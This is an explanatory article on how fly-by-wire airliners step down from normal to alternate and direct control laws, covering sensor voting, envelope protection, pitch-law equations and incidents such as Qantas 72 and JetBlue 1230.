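# Degraded control laws and reversion modes in fly-by-wire aircraft

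## What is a control law, and why does an aircraft need more than one?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors turn the pilot's movements of a stick or control wheel into electrical signals, and flight control computers use these to calculate how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. The rule for that calculation is called a control law. Fly-by-wire airliners have several because the most capable law depends on good measurements of airspeed, altitude and airflow, and those measurements sometimes fail, as do the computers themselves. The aircraft then changes to a simpler law, which needs less information and gives the pilot less help. This change is called a reversion, though accident investigators also call it a reconfiguration.

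### Surfaces, trim and stall

An aircraft rotates about three axes. *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a main control surface for each. The elevator, at the rear of the horizontal tail, controls pitch, which is the nose moving up or down. The ailerons, near the wingtips, move in opposite directions to control roll, in which one wing drops as the other rises. The rudder, on the fin, controls yaw, which is the nose swinging left or right. Many aircraft also have spoilers, panels that rise from the wing and reduce its lift. Raising them on only one wing makes that wing drop.

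An aircraft flies hands-off at only a few combinations of speed, attitude and power. At any other, the pilot must hold a steady force on the controls or trim that force away. Light aircraft usually trim with a small tab on the elevator. On most jets, a motor and screw tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that carries the elevator. On fly-by-wire airliners the computers normally trim the aircraft (autotrim), but a pilot who loses autotrim in a reversion must trim manually.

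The FAA defines a wing's angle of attack as the angle between the oncoming air and the chord line, a straight line from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the air separates from the upper surface and the wing stalls. *Angle of Attack Awareness*, an FAA fact sheet, explains that a given wing in a given configuration stalls at the same angle whatever the speed, although pilots often think of a stall as a matter of flying too slowly. The published "stalling speed" assumes a particular weight and a load factor of 1 g, meaning that the wings carry exactly the aircraft's weight. In a hard pull-up they carry more, so the aircraft stalls at a higher speed. A computer therefore needs to know the angle of attack to prevent stalls, and it gets this measurement from small probes on the outside of the fuselage, which can freeze.

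### From the stick to the surface

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2006), by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the path of a command. The pilot tilts a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat. The flight control computers interpret the tilt and send signals to the actuators, the mostly hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces. Accelerometers, gyroscopes and the air data and inertial reference units measure the aircraft's response and send the measurements back to the computers, which adjust the surfaces again. Each reference unit has an air data part, which calculates speed, altitude and angle of attack from probe measurements, and an inertial part, which senses the aircraft's motion.

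When the autopilot is on, it replaces the pilot's input at the start of this path. The flight control computers (five to seven, depending on the aircraft type) receive commands from the autopilot's own two computers instead of from the stick. The autopilot determines where the aircraft should go, and the control law converts its commands into movements of the control surfaces, just as it does with the pilot's commands.

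A control law determines how an aircraft responds to a pilot's stick movement. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, a pilot who pulls the stick halfway back under Airbus's normal law in flight is requesting a certain load factor, the same at any speed, and the computers move the elevator as needed to produce it. Under direct law, the same pull sets the elevator to a certain position, so how sharply the nose rises depends on airspeed, as it does in an aircraft with cable-operated controls.

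Normal law also contains envelope protection. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes, loads and angles of attack within which the aircraft stays controllable and its structure safe. Traverse and colleagues explain that the protections add their own orders to the pilot's. To avoid a mountain or another aircraft, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the software keeps the wing just short of the stall. Airbus lists similar limits on overspeed, on steep climbs, dives and banks, and on structural load, along with functions that add thrust when the aircraft is running out of energy. It reports 89% fewer accidents from loss of control in flight for the generation of airliners with these protections. The software may not account for all of that difference, because newer airliners also have different displays, engines and crew training, but the figure helps explain why manufacturers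 want the protections and why losing them matters.

### From cables to computers

Early aircraft used rods, cables and pulleys to connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, and light aircraft still do. As aircraft grew larger and faster, the forces on the surfaces became too great for pilots to overcome by muscle alone, so designers added hydraulic power to the mechanical system.

Concorde was the first civil aircraft with an electrical flight control system. Its analogue electronics made the control surfaces follow the pilot's commands and added corrections for stability, with a mechanical backup on all three axes. Digital systems arrived at the start of the 1980s on aircraft such as the Airbus A310, where they moved only the slats, flaps and spoilers. Engineers could design these systems to switch off after a fault because the crew could keep flying without them, with some extra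 work.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, removed that option. Its computers controlled all the surfaces electrically, through laws of the kind described above, and Traverse and colleagues write that the system had to be available under all circumstances. Some mechanical control of the stabiliser and rudder remained, but only to keep the aircraft in the air for a while. A system that may not switch off needs something simpler to fall back on, which is why there are additional control laws.

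Boeing followed in the mid-1990s with the 777, which its designers wanted to feel like an aircraft with mechanical controls. According to SKYbrary, when a 777 pilot approaches the edge of the flight envelope, the controls become harder to move and warnings sound, but the pilot can still exceed the limits by applying more force. An Airbus in normal law prevents the pilot from exceeding them. False data can cause either system to respond wrongly, but only the Airbus design can leave the pilot unable to override the software.

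### When a protection acts on false data

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing near Pamplona, Spain. Shortly before 31,000 feet, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the airspeed scale and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend. The crew took about a minute to stop the descent, at roughly 27,000 feet, according to the interim report from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015).

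Two of the angle-of-attack probes had blocked during the climb. *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2014-0267-E* (2014), from the European aviation regulator EASA, explains how a blocked probe can push an aircraft downwards. The angle at which the stall protection starts to act falls as the Mach number rises, that is, as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound. A probe stuck at a fixed value is therefore harmless until the aircraft, climbing and accelerating, brings the threshold down to that value. The protection then commands the nose down, even though the wing is nowhere near a stall. In a healthy aircraft this would lower the measured angle and the command would end, but a stuck probe keeps reporting the same angle. If the aircraft also gains speed as it descends, the threshold drops further and the command persists. In the worst case, EASA warned, a pilot holding the stick fully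 back could not override the command.

The flight control computers compare their sensors with one another, but two probes frozen at the same angle give matching readings. The comparison therefore did not turn the protection off, and the crew had to do it themselves. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, an entry in an accident database, reports that they called the airline's maintenance department, where a technician suggested switching off air data reference number 3. That did not help. About forty minutes after the first call, the technician wrote that probes 1 and 2 might both have frozen, and the crew switched off number 2. The aircraft went into alternate law, and the crew no longer had to apply pressure to the stick to hold altitude. They flew on to Munich and landed safely.

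A month later, as *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* records, Airbus warned every operator of the A320 family. EASA extended the warning to the A330 and A340, which had the same systems. The remedy in the American version, published in the Federal Register (2015), is to keep one air data reference on and turn the other two off. The FAA estimated that adding this page to the flight manual would take one hour's labour, or $85 per aeroplane. The page also includes a caution that the crew may then get false stall warnings, because the reference they keep may be faulty. These are still much less serious than the original problem, because a pilot can ignore them.

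A protection with bad inputs can therefore be worse than none, so a designer has to decide in advance what the aircraft should give up when its inputs become doubtful. Airbus drops the functions that depend on the missing data and keeps the others. According to Traverse and colleagues, the protections are complete when all three reference units are working. With only one left, the stick still commands load factor, but warnings replace the hard limits. With none, the aircraft flies in direct law. Airbus says that the normal-law protections survive any single failure and that only certain multiple failures remove them. That does not seem to hold for every type. In SKYbrary's description of the A330, a fault in one elevator triggers alternate law and removes the limit on pitch attitude.

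The resulting laws form a hierarchy. On Airbus aircraft, normal law has all the protections, alternate law has some, and direct law has none. Below these, a mechanical backup lets the crew hold the aircraft roughly level while they restart the computers. The 777's normal, secondary and direct modes correspond loosely to these three laws, and its final backup is a set of cables to the stabiliser and some of the spoilers.

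### Autopilot disconnection, computer switchover and reversion

A reversion is easy to confuse with the autopilot disconnecting or one flight control computer taking over from another. A single fault can cause all three within seconds, but each can also happen alone.

The autopilot can disconnect without changing the control law. This happens whenever a pilot presses the disconnect button. On Airbus aircraft, the autopilot also disconnects automatically when the high angle-of-attack or high-speed protection activates, and both protections are part of normal law. When the co-pilot near Pamplona took over from the autopilot by hand, the aircraft was still in normal law, and a protection overrode the co-pilot's stick inputs.

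A computer can fail without changing the control law. In the A340-600, which Traverse and colleagues use as their example, one primary computer controls pitch while others stand by, powered up. If that computer or one of its actuators fails, the next computer takes over almost at once, with little or no jerk at the control surfaces, and the pilots normally don't have to do anything. Any one of the four computers can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety targets, and the fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one already broken.

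These handovers do not always go smoothly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board record reproduced in NTSB Reports' *Premium research interface* (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, gives the preliminary finding that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the airline attributes the upset to the second of these computers and notes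 that the autopilot stayed on. Neither the BEA nor the airline reports a change of control law.

Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in the flight controls and asked for changes to about 6,000 aircraft, as ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reported. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued the following July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command, far enough to overload the structure. A fly-by-wire system can therefore malfunction dangerously without a reversion, even while the autopilot stays on.

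The law can also change while every flight control computer is healthy and the autopilot remains available. Near Pamplona, the problem was in the probes. Once the crew had forced the aircraft into alternate law, the autopilot and autotrim worked again, so the crew had more automation than in normal law. According to SKYbrary, the 777 always loses the autopilot in secondary and direct modes. The A330 always loses it in direct law, but in alternate law the loss depends on what has failed.

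Airbus has been making its autopilots better able to keep working when sensors fail. According to Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023), the A350 was the company's first aircraft with an autopilot that could compensate for some system and sensor failures and stay in control. Airbus has been bringing the same ability to the A320 and A330 since 2020. Airbus' *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements* (2026) offers A330 operators an autopilot that is more robust to air data failures. Airbus wants fewer crews to face a sudden loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust because it can startle them, according to the company's safety magazine.

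## How does the aircraft decide to step down?

An Airbus changes to a simpler law when its remaining flight control computers and sensors can no longer support the law in use. Automatic checks establish what still works by comparing the computers with one another and comparing the sensor readings they receive. After most failed checks, a spare takes over and the law stays the same. The aircraft reverts when no spares are left, or when readings conflict and the computers cannot determine which is right.

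### Computers in pairs

A flight control system must never send a wrong signal to a control surface, and it must also keep working. Traverse and colleagues call these requirements safety and availability. They conflict because the surest way to avoid wrong signals is to shut a computer down at the first sign of trouble. Airbus pairs its computers to catch wrong signals and installs spares to keep the system working when computers shut down.

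Each flight control computer has two channels, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel calculates the order for a control surface and sends it, and the monitoring channel checks that the command channel is working correctly. If their results differ by too much, the channel that detects the difference opens relays that cut the whole computer off from the rest of the aircraft, because the difference alone is not enough to identify the faulty channel. The monitoring channel can also switch off a valve on the actuator, which puts the actuator on standby.

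The standby computers then take over in a fixed order. On the A340-600, pitch control passes from the first primary computer (PRIM 1) to PRIM 2, then to a secondary computer (SEC 1), and finally to the other SEC. PRIM 1 moves both elevators with one hydraulic system and tilts the stabiliser with one electric motor, while PRIM 2 uses two other hydraulic systems and a different motor. Airbus keeps the standby computers powered so that a hidden fault shows up before they have to take over.

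Airbus builds its primary and secondary computers differently so that the same fault does not disable them all. On the A380, the two types use different processors, and engineers wrote separate specifications and used different tools to generate the code. The two channels inside each computer share a hardware design but run different software. The secondary computers are also deliberately simpler and lack some functions, including envelope protection. An aircraft that has lost all its primary computers can therefore keep flying, but without the software for the full normal law.

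Traverse and colleagues describe two flights on which this difference mattered. On one, an A320 lost both of its elevator and aileron computers (ELACs, its equivalent of the primary computers) after the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. A batch of ELACs contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in the specification. On the other, an unusual failure of a single component disabled the logic of all three primary computers of an A340 until a reset restored them. More spares of the same design might not have helped in either case. The difference is also becoming harder to maintain, because fewer companies supply electronic components and two teams choosing independently may pick the same part. Airbus now has the teams agree to choose different ones.

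A computer fault led to a reversion on a Northwest Airlines A320 on 18 March 1996. The aircraft pitched without a command as it levelled off at 37,000 feet, according to the US accident investigator, the NTSB. The captain reported a message about a pitch fault in ELAC 2, which cleared itself. A few minutes later the crew received messages about a fault in an elevator actuator, a pitch fault in ELAC 1 and a change to alternate law. They returned to Detroit, and none of the 110 people on board were hurt.

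In the 1990s, the Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh described a different arrangement on the 777. The aircraft has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different makes that perform the same calculations. By comparing the three results, a computer can identify a faulty processor and carry on without it, whereas an Airbus pair would have to shut down. The 777 then takes the middle value of the three computers' commands, so one computer sending a wrong command cannot move a surface by itself.

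### Comparing three airspeeds

Comparing computers does not help if they all receive the same false reading. Airliners therefore carry several sets of sensors, and the flight control computers compare their readings too. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation of the loss of Air France flight 447, describes how the A330's three primary computers compare airspeed readings.

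Normally the computers use the median of three measured speeds. If one speed moves too far from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. If those two then move too far apart, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2 law. In this version of alternate law, the stick still commands a load factor in pitch, but in roll it moves the ailerons and spoilers directly.

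The speeds in this table are invented, and so is the rule that a gap of more than 50 knots is too large.

| Moment | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed used | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 272 | 274 | 271 | 272 (median) | Normal |
| Speed 3 drops | 272 | 274 | 190 | 273 (average of 1 and 2, after the computers reject 3) | Normal |
| Speed 2 drops too | 272 | 220 | rejected | none | Alternate 2 |

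Even before the computers reject any reading, a false one affects the median less than the average. When speed 3 drops to 190 knots, the average of all three falls to 245, but the median stays at 272. One false reading, however large its error, cannot move the median outside the range of the two good ones. With only two readings left, this advantage disappears. In the last row, speed 1 is still correct, but comparing it with speed 2 doesn't show which of them is right. Keeping the full protections would require guessing, so the computers stop using both speeds and drop some of the protections.

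The computers also check the speed they have selected. If it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, they change to alternate 2 law even if the three readings agree. Suppose the speeds in the first row fall to 230, 233 and 229 knots within a second. They are still within four knots of one another, so the comparison detects no fault, but the median has fallen by 42 knots. An airliner in cruise cannot actually lose 30 knots in a second, because it would have to decelerate at about 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity. The fall is much more likely to come from the probes, which ice crystals can block almost simultaneously, as they probably did on flight 447. Neither check, as BEA describes them, would detect a shared error that grew by 20 knots a second.

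The autopilot's computers run their own checks on the same data. They need at least two valid air data references and two valid inertial references, and they treat a reference as invalid if it differs too much from the other two. If too few remain, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. Once two speeds agree again, the autopilot and automatic thrust can become available, but a pilot has to press a button to re-engage them. A short disturbance in the airspeeds can therefore disconnect the autopilot and cause a reversion at almost the same time, although different computers handle each.

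An aircraft can also revert because of what it is doing, without any sensor or computer fault. If the A330 banks beyond 125 degrees, for example, it changes to an abnormal attitudes law, a form of alternate 2 law that gives the pilot as much roll control as possible and turns off autotrim. More generally, according to Traverse and colleagues, the computers use only a simple law based on the positions of the stick and control surfaces when the aircraft is far outside its certified flight envelope.

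### When the comparison fails

Comparing three sensors works if no more than one is wrong at a time. The software also has to distinguish a brief disturbance, which it should ignore, from a lasting fault, for which it should reject the sensor. Two upsets show how each of these conditions can fail. In both, the software kept using false data and the aircraft stayed in normal law when a reversion would have been safer.

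On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 cruising off Western Australia, pitched down twice within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the upset to one air data inertial reference unit, which had begun sending brief false values, including spikes in angle of attack. The flight control computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, with unit 3 as a check. If either of those angles jumped away from the median of all three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the false angle lasted for more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

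This filter could handle a single short spike or a long-lasting error, but not certain patterns of repeated spikes. On flight 72, each spike was too short to make the computers reject the unit. When another spike was present as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as a real angle of attack, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus redesigned the filter. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist who advised the investigation, told Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray* (2025) that the investigators never found the fundamental cause of the spikes, though he believes a cosmic ray probably struck the unit.

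On Lufthansa flight 1829, the A321 near Pamplona, the two frozen probes agreed, so the median came from one of them and the working probe looked faulty. Two frozen probes had also agreed on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, which crashed in 2008. When sensors share a fault, comparing their readings can therefore make matters worse, because the computers may reject the only correct one.

This also explains why the maintenance technician's first suggestion had no effect. Switching off air data reference 3 removed the data from the working probe and left the two frozen ones in agreement. Switching off number 2 removed the data from one of the frozen probes, and without two matching angles the computers could no longer support normal law.

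Better software can catch some of these shared faults. An FAA directive requires the whole A320 family to have L97+ standard ELAC software, which is better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack probes, including several at once. The aircraft can also compare a sensor with a different kind of instrument, which is unlikely to fail in the same way. According to Traverse and colleagues, Airbus already does this when only one air data and inertial unit is left, comparing its output with independent sources such as an accelerometer.

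If the checks were strict enough to react to every small disagreement, however, they would take protections away from pilots whose aircraft are working properly. Traverse and colleagues acknowledge that Airbus found its failure detection difficult to tune, and that a monitor that reports too often is a burden to airlines. The best way to combine readings also depends on what the computers will do with them. For the A330's stall warning in alternate and direct law, the computers use the highest valid angle of attack, so a probe stuck at a low angle cannot prevent the warning, but one stuck at a high angle can trigger it falsely.

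### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320, pitched down with its autopilot on, injuring 22 of the 124 people on board. The crew diverted to Tampa. The suspected cause was a flight control computer, not a sensor. JetBlue's defect report, quoted by AeroInside, records a pitch fault in ELAC 2, which the airline replaced. The two ELACs later went to Thales in France for examination with US investigators present, according to NTSB Reports.

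The fault message and the probable switchover between ELACs fit a design in which a computer disconnects when it detects an internal disagreement, and another takes over. But the monitoring channel should catch a wrong command and the handover should be smooth, so neither the fault nor the switchover explains how the elevator could move far enough to injure people.

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert it sent to operators on 28 November, identifies a vulnerability to solar flares in the ELAC B computer when it runs software standard L104. Earlier standards did not have the problem. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight, either by loading the old software or by exchanging the computers. It allowed three hours' work per aircraft.

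European and US regulators made this mandatory on the same day. Airlines could still fly an affected aircraft to a maintenance base, without passengers and in no more than three flights. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change. On 8 July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency directive with a permanent one. It still requires airlines to remove L104 from the affected aircraft, but they may now install later approved computers as well as those with L103+.

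The documents differ in how firmly they blame the software. In announcing the new directive, EASA attributes the problem to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" and writes that it "manifested itself" on flight 1230. The directive itself is more cautious, as is the US investigators' record, which describes the software's design as only a possible contributing factor. The investigators published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026 but no final one, and their record lists the investigation as ongoing. The decision to remove L104 rests on good evidence of a weakness, since Airbus identified it and two regulators acted on it, but there is much less evidence that radiation triggered it on this flight.

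Airbus's public statement (2025) referred to "intense solar radiation", which puzzled Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), they point out that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. A large solar event came later, on 11 November, and briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times the normal level, according to their model. Dyer suggested to Space.com that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system might have struck the computer instead. This is possible because cosmic rays reach aircraft all the time, but it is conjecture. Airbus could also be right that L104 is vulnerable to solar flares, even if no flare affected this flight.

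Ryden and Dyer call the upset "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72. The aircraft moved in a similar way, but on the Qantas flight, false data came from a reference unit outside the flight control computers, and the computers' filter let it through. On the JetBlue flight, the suspected fault was inside a flight control computer. Comparing sensor readings might not catch such a fault, so the aircraft would have to rely on the paired channels and on protection within the software.

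*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes what that protection can look like. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. The main defence is redundancy, because one particle will normally affect only one channel and the others can outvote it. Airliners also tend to have memory that corrects such errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. Software can add another safeguard. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, the developers kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the software could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

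Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software lacked enough protection of this kind. Airbus had released no further details when the article appeared in May 2026. Airbus's alert fits part of this guess, since it lists L104 as a modification supporting "Safety Beyond Standard", Airbus's programme to make its autopilots better able to survive sensor failures. If Daniels is right, an upgrade meant to keep crews from suddenly losing automation also allowed a single corrupted value to move the elevator.

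## What changes for the pilot at each step?

A reversion can change what the stick commands, which protections remain, or both. On an Airbus, a reversion often removes stall protection but leaves pitch control the same, so the aircraft can still feel almost normal to fly.

### The Airbus laws in order

The table describes an A330 in flight. It draws on SKYbrary and on a 2005 Airbus training manual for the A330 and A340, which Albright, a pilot who writes about aviation accidents, quotes at length.

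| Law | Stick in pitch | Stick in roll | Protections | Autotrim | Typical triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Angle of attack, high speed, pitch attitude, bank, load factor | Yes | None |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor and bank; warnings and weaker functions for low and high speed | Yes | Fault in one elevator or in the stabiliser; loss of slat or flap position sensors |
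| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Load factor; sometimes the weaker speed functions | Yes | Both engines stop; faults in two air data or two inertial references; faults in all spoilers |
| Direct | Position of elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | None; stall and overspeed warnings remain | No | All three primary computers or all three inertial references fail; faults in both elevators |
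| Mechanical backup | No effect; the trim wheel moves the stabiliser | No effect; the pedals move the rudder | None | No | Total loss of electrical power or of the flight control computers |

In normal law, the aircraft holds its present path when the pilot releases the stick. At bank angles up to 33 degrees, the computers hold the bank and add the lift needed for a level turn. If the pilot releases the stick at a steeper bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. With the stick held fully to one side, the aircraft stops rolling at 67 degrees. A level turn requires a load factor of 1/cos(bank angle), which at 67 degrees is about 2.5 g, the limit for most airliners with flaps retracted.

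The training manual instructs pilots to pull the stick fully back to avoid the ground. In normal law, the load factor limit acts first, and the angle-of-attack limit takes over as the aircraft slows. In alternate law, the load factor limit still works but the angle-of-attack limit does not, so the same pull could stall the aircraft.

In alternate 1 law, the aircraft otherwise handles much as it does in normal law. In alternate 2 law, according to the manual, it seems very sensitive in roll and no longer holds its bank angle. BEA adds that the pilot has to keep correcting any tendency to roll because there is no aileron trim. The aircraft needs almost no correction in pitch.

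In direct law, the pilot must control pitch directly too. The elevators are powerful at high speed, so the manual calls for small inputs. Adding thrust raises the nose and reducing it lowers the nose, and the pilot has to trim out each change with the trim wheel. In the mechanical backup, which Airbus does not intend for landing, the pilot turns the trim wheel a little, waits for the aircraft to respond, and turns it again. Pressing a rudder pedal makes the aircraft roll after a slight delay.

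The abnormal attitudes law is outside this sequence, because an extreme attitude triggers it instead of a failure.

The triggers are less certain than a table makes them look. According to the training manual, losing all three air data references normally leads to direct law. But according to BEA, the computers on flight 447's A330 change to alternate 2B, a variant of alternate law, when they reject all three references. The manual may be referring to units that have failed outright and BEA to units whose data the computers have rejected, but neither document explains the difference.

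Pilots get regular practice with one part of direct law. Below 100 feet on every approach, normal law connects the stick directly to the elevators and switches off autotrim. It also adds a slight nose-down command, so the pilot has to pull back gradually to land, as in a conventional aircraft. Alternate law changes to direct law at the same height. Pitch handling just before touchdown is therefore similar in all three laws. The large differences are at cruising altitude, where, as BEA points out, airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand.

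The details differ on other Airbus types. AOPA's magazine article *A fly-by-wire future?* describes only one alternate law for the A320, in which cruder low-speed and high-speed functions replace the pitch and bank limits. The A320's stall warning threshold often does not depend on Mach number. The A330's threshold falls as Mach number rises, and at Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5 degrees above the aircraft's normal cruise angle of attack.

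In *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001), Briere, Favre and Traverse expected later designs to have no mechanical controls for the rudder and stabiliser. The A380 and A350 have an electrical backup instead. According to Traverse and colleagues, Airbus used the A380's system as the starting point for the A350's.

### The pitch law in equations

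Airbus has published the broad structure of its pitch law several times since the A320. Strothteicher and Fezans (2026), in *Combined Design of Gain-Scheduled C-star and Maneuver Load Alleviation Laws*, use a similar structure for a research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. They start from what pilots notice. At high speed, a small change in pitch greatly changes the load factor, so pilots judge a manoeuvre by how heavy they feel. At low speed the load factor varies less, and they go by how fast the nose is moving. A quantity called C\* (pronounced "C-star") combines the two:

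C\* = Δn_z + (V_co / g) q

Here Δn_z is the load factor above or below 1 g, q is the pitch rate in radians per second, and g is the acceleration of gravity. V_co is a fixed crossover speed of 122 metres per second (about 237 knots). The full definition has another term because the cockpit is ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity.

In a steady pull-up, the flight path curves upwards as fast as the nose rises, and this takes an extra load factor of Δn_z = Vq/g, where V is the aircraft's speed. Substituting for q gives

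C\* = Δn_z (1 + V_co / V)

At V_co, load factor and pitch rate contribute equally to C\*. If the pilot pulls an extra 0.2 g at a cruising speed of 244 metres per second, the nose rises about half a degree per second, and load factor makes up two-thirds of C\*. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, the nose rises 1.6 degrees per second for the same 0.2 g, and load factor makes up just over a third.

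Strothteicher and Fezans use C\* to judge whether the aircraft responds as a pilot would want. The controller itself works on load factor. If nose-up elevator counts as positive, its command to the elevator is roughly

δ_e = K_F n_ref + K_I ∫ (n_ref − Δn_z) dt − K_q q − K_n Δn_z

where n_ref is the change in load factor that the pilot requests with the stick. The first term moves the elevator as soon as the stick moves, and the last two steady the response. The integral adds up the remaining error over time, so the elevator keeps moving until there is no error left. The gains, written K, vary with airspeed and Mach number, because the same elevator movement has more effect in faster air.

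An Airbus can lose its airspeed measurements and still fly a load factor law because load factor and pitch rate come from accelerometers and gyroscopes. The computers need airspeed only to set the gains, and without it they can use fixed ones. According to BEA, in alternate 2B they use gains suited to 330 knots when the flaps are retracted. This hardly changes the handling unless the aircraft is unusually slow.

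When the pilot releases the stick, n_ref is zero, and the integrator moves the elevator until Δn_z is also zero. The flight path curves at a rate of about gΔn_z/V, so it then stays straight, even if the aircraft is slowing down.

Lift depends on the square of the speed. If the aircraft loses 20% of its speed, it needs a 56% higher lift coefficient to keep the same lift, and this requires a larger angle of attack. The controller raises the nose, and autotrim moves the stabiliser so that the elevator does not have to hold the load. The stick stays centred throughout. This behaviour is called neutral speed stability.

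In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull the stick further and further back, so its position gives a sense of how far the speed has drifted. According to BEA, the certification authorities accepted the loss of this cue because envelope protection would keep the aircraft from stalling. Alternate law removes that protection without restoring the cue.

### How Boeing restores the cue

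Boeing's 777 uses a law called C\*U, which adds a term for speed. A pseudonymous engineer who discusses Boeing's design choices in the pilots' forum thread *B777 pitch control* gives it as

C\*U = C\* + K_U (V_ref − V)

V_ref is the speed the pilot has trimmed the aircraft for. The control column commands a value of C\*U, which is zero when the column is released. If the aircraft slows below V_ref, the speed term becomes positive, so the controller has to make C\* negative to keep the sum at zero. It lowers the nose, and the aircraft speeds up again.

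If the pilot instead holds a steady pull, the aircraft eventually settles on a straight path, where C\* is zero. Its speed is then below V_ref by an amount that matches the pull. For example, if a certain pull corresponds to 10 knots, an aircraft trimmed for 250 knots will settle at 240, and the pilot will have to keep pulling to stay there. A steady column command on the 777 does change the aircraft's speed, according to the glossary of the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997).

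The 777 brings back only some of the work of flying a conventional aircraft. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains that pilots have to trim for a new speed but not after lowering the flaps or landing gear. The trim switches change V_ref, and the computers move the stabiliser. The computers reject any V_ref below a set minimum, so a pilot cannot trim away the force that warns of very slow flight.

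### A slow loss of speed, law by law

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 250 knots, with the autopilot and automatic thrust off. The pilot has trimmed it and let go of the controls. The engines produce slightly too little thrust to hold that speed, so the aircraft loses one knot per second as long as it stays level. It stalls at 160 knots, and on the Airbus versions the angle-of-attack protection, where available, begins at 175 knots. These numbers are invented to illustrate how differently the laws respond.

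| Law | With the controls untouched | To stay level, the pilot must |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus normal | Stays level down to 175 knots, then descends at about that speed | Do nothing at first, then pull |
| Airbus alternate, without low-speed functions | Stays level until it stalls at 160 knots | Do nothing |
| Airbus direct | Soon begins to descend and settles near 250 knots | Pull back more and more |
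| Boeing 777 normal | Soon begins to descend and settles at 250 knots | Pull back more and more |

In Airbus normal law, autotrim stops when the protection begins. According to the training manual, an aircraft with its stick released then descends gently at a constant angle of attack, which maintains its speed. To stay level, the pilot now has to pull back on the stick for the first time since the speed began to fall. If the pilot keeps pulling, the engines normally go to full thrust automatically.

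In alternate law, the stall warning sounds at 1.03 times the stalling speed, according to the manual. That is about 165 knots here, or five seconds before the stall. Some versions of alternate law also add a nose-down command at low airspeed, before the warning sounds, but the pilot can still stall the aircraft. This command requires a valid airspeed, so it is unavailable after some of the failures that cause the reversion. The BEA confirms that an A330 without its protections can stall in alternate law with no stick input if the thrust is too low for the flight path.

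In direct law, the elevators and stabiliser stay where the pilot left them. If the speed falls, the wings produce less lift, the path curves downwards, the nose follows, and the aircraft speeds up. It may rise and fall a few times before it settles. This works because the airframe is naturally stable. Briere and colleagues explain that Airbus kept the centre of gravity far enough forward to avoid needing artificial stabilisation, partly so that the mechanical backup would work.

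Direct law, which has no protections, is therefore safer in this example than the law above it, but that is not true in every situation. Direct law does nothing to stop a pilot from pulling too hard, and its sensitive elevators make that easier to do at high cruise altitudes.

### What changes on a Boeing

The 777 and 787 have normal, secondary and direct modes. Bartley writes that a complete loss of air data puts the 777 in secondary mode. The computers still calculate commands for the control surfaces, but more simply and without envelope protection. The aircraft enters direct mode if all three primary computers fail or the electronics that drive the actuators cannot use the computers' commands. Those electronics then take the pilot's inputs straight from the column, wheel and pedals.

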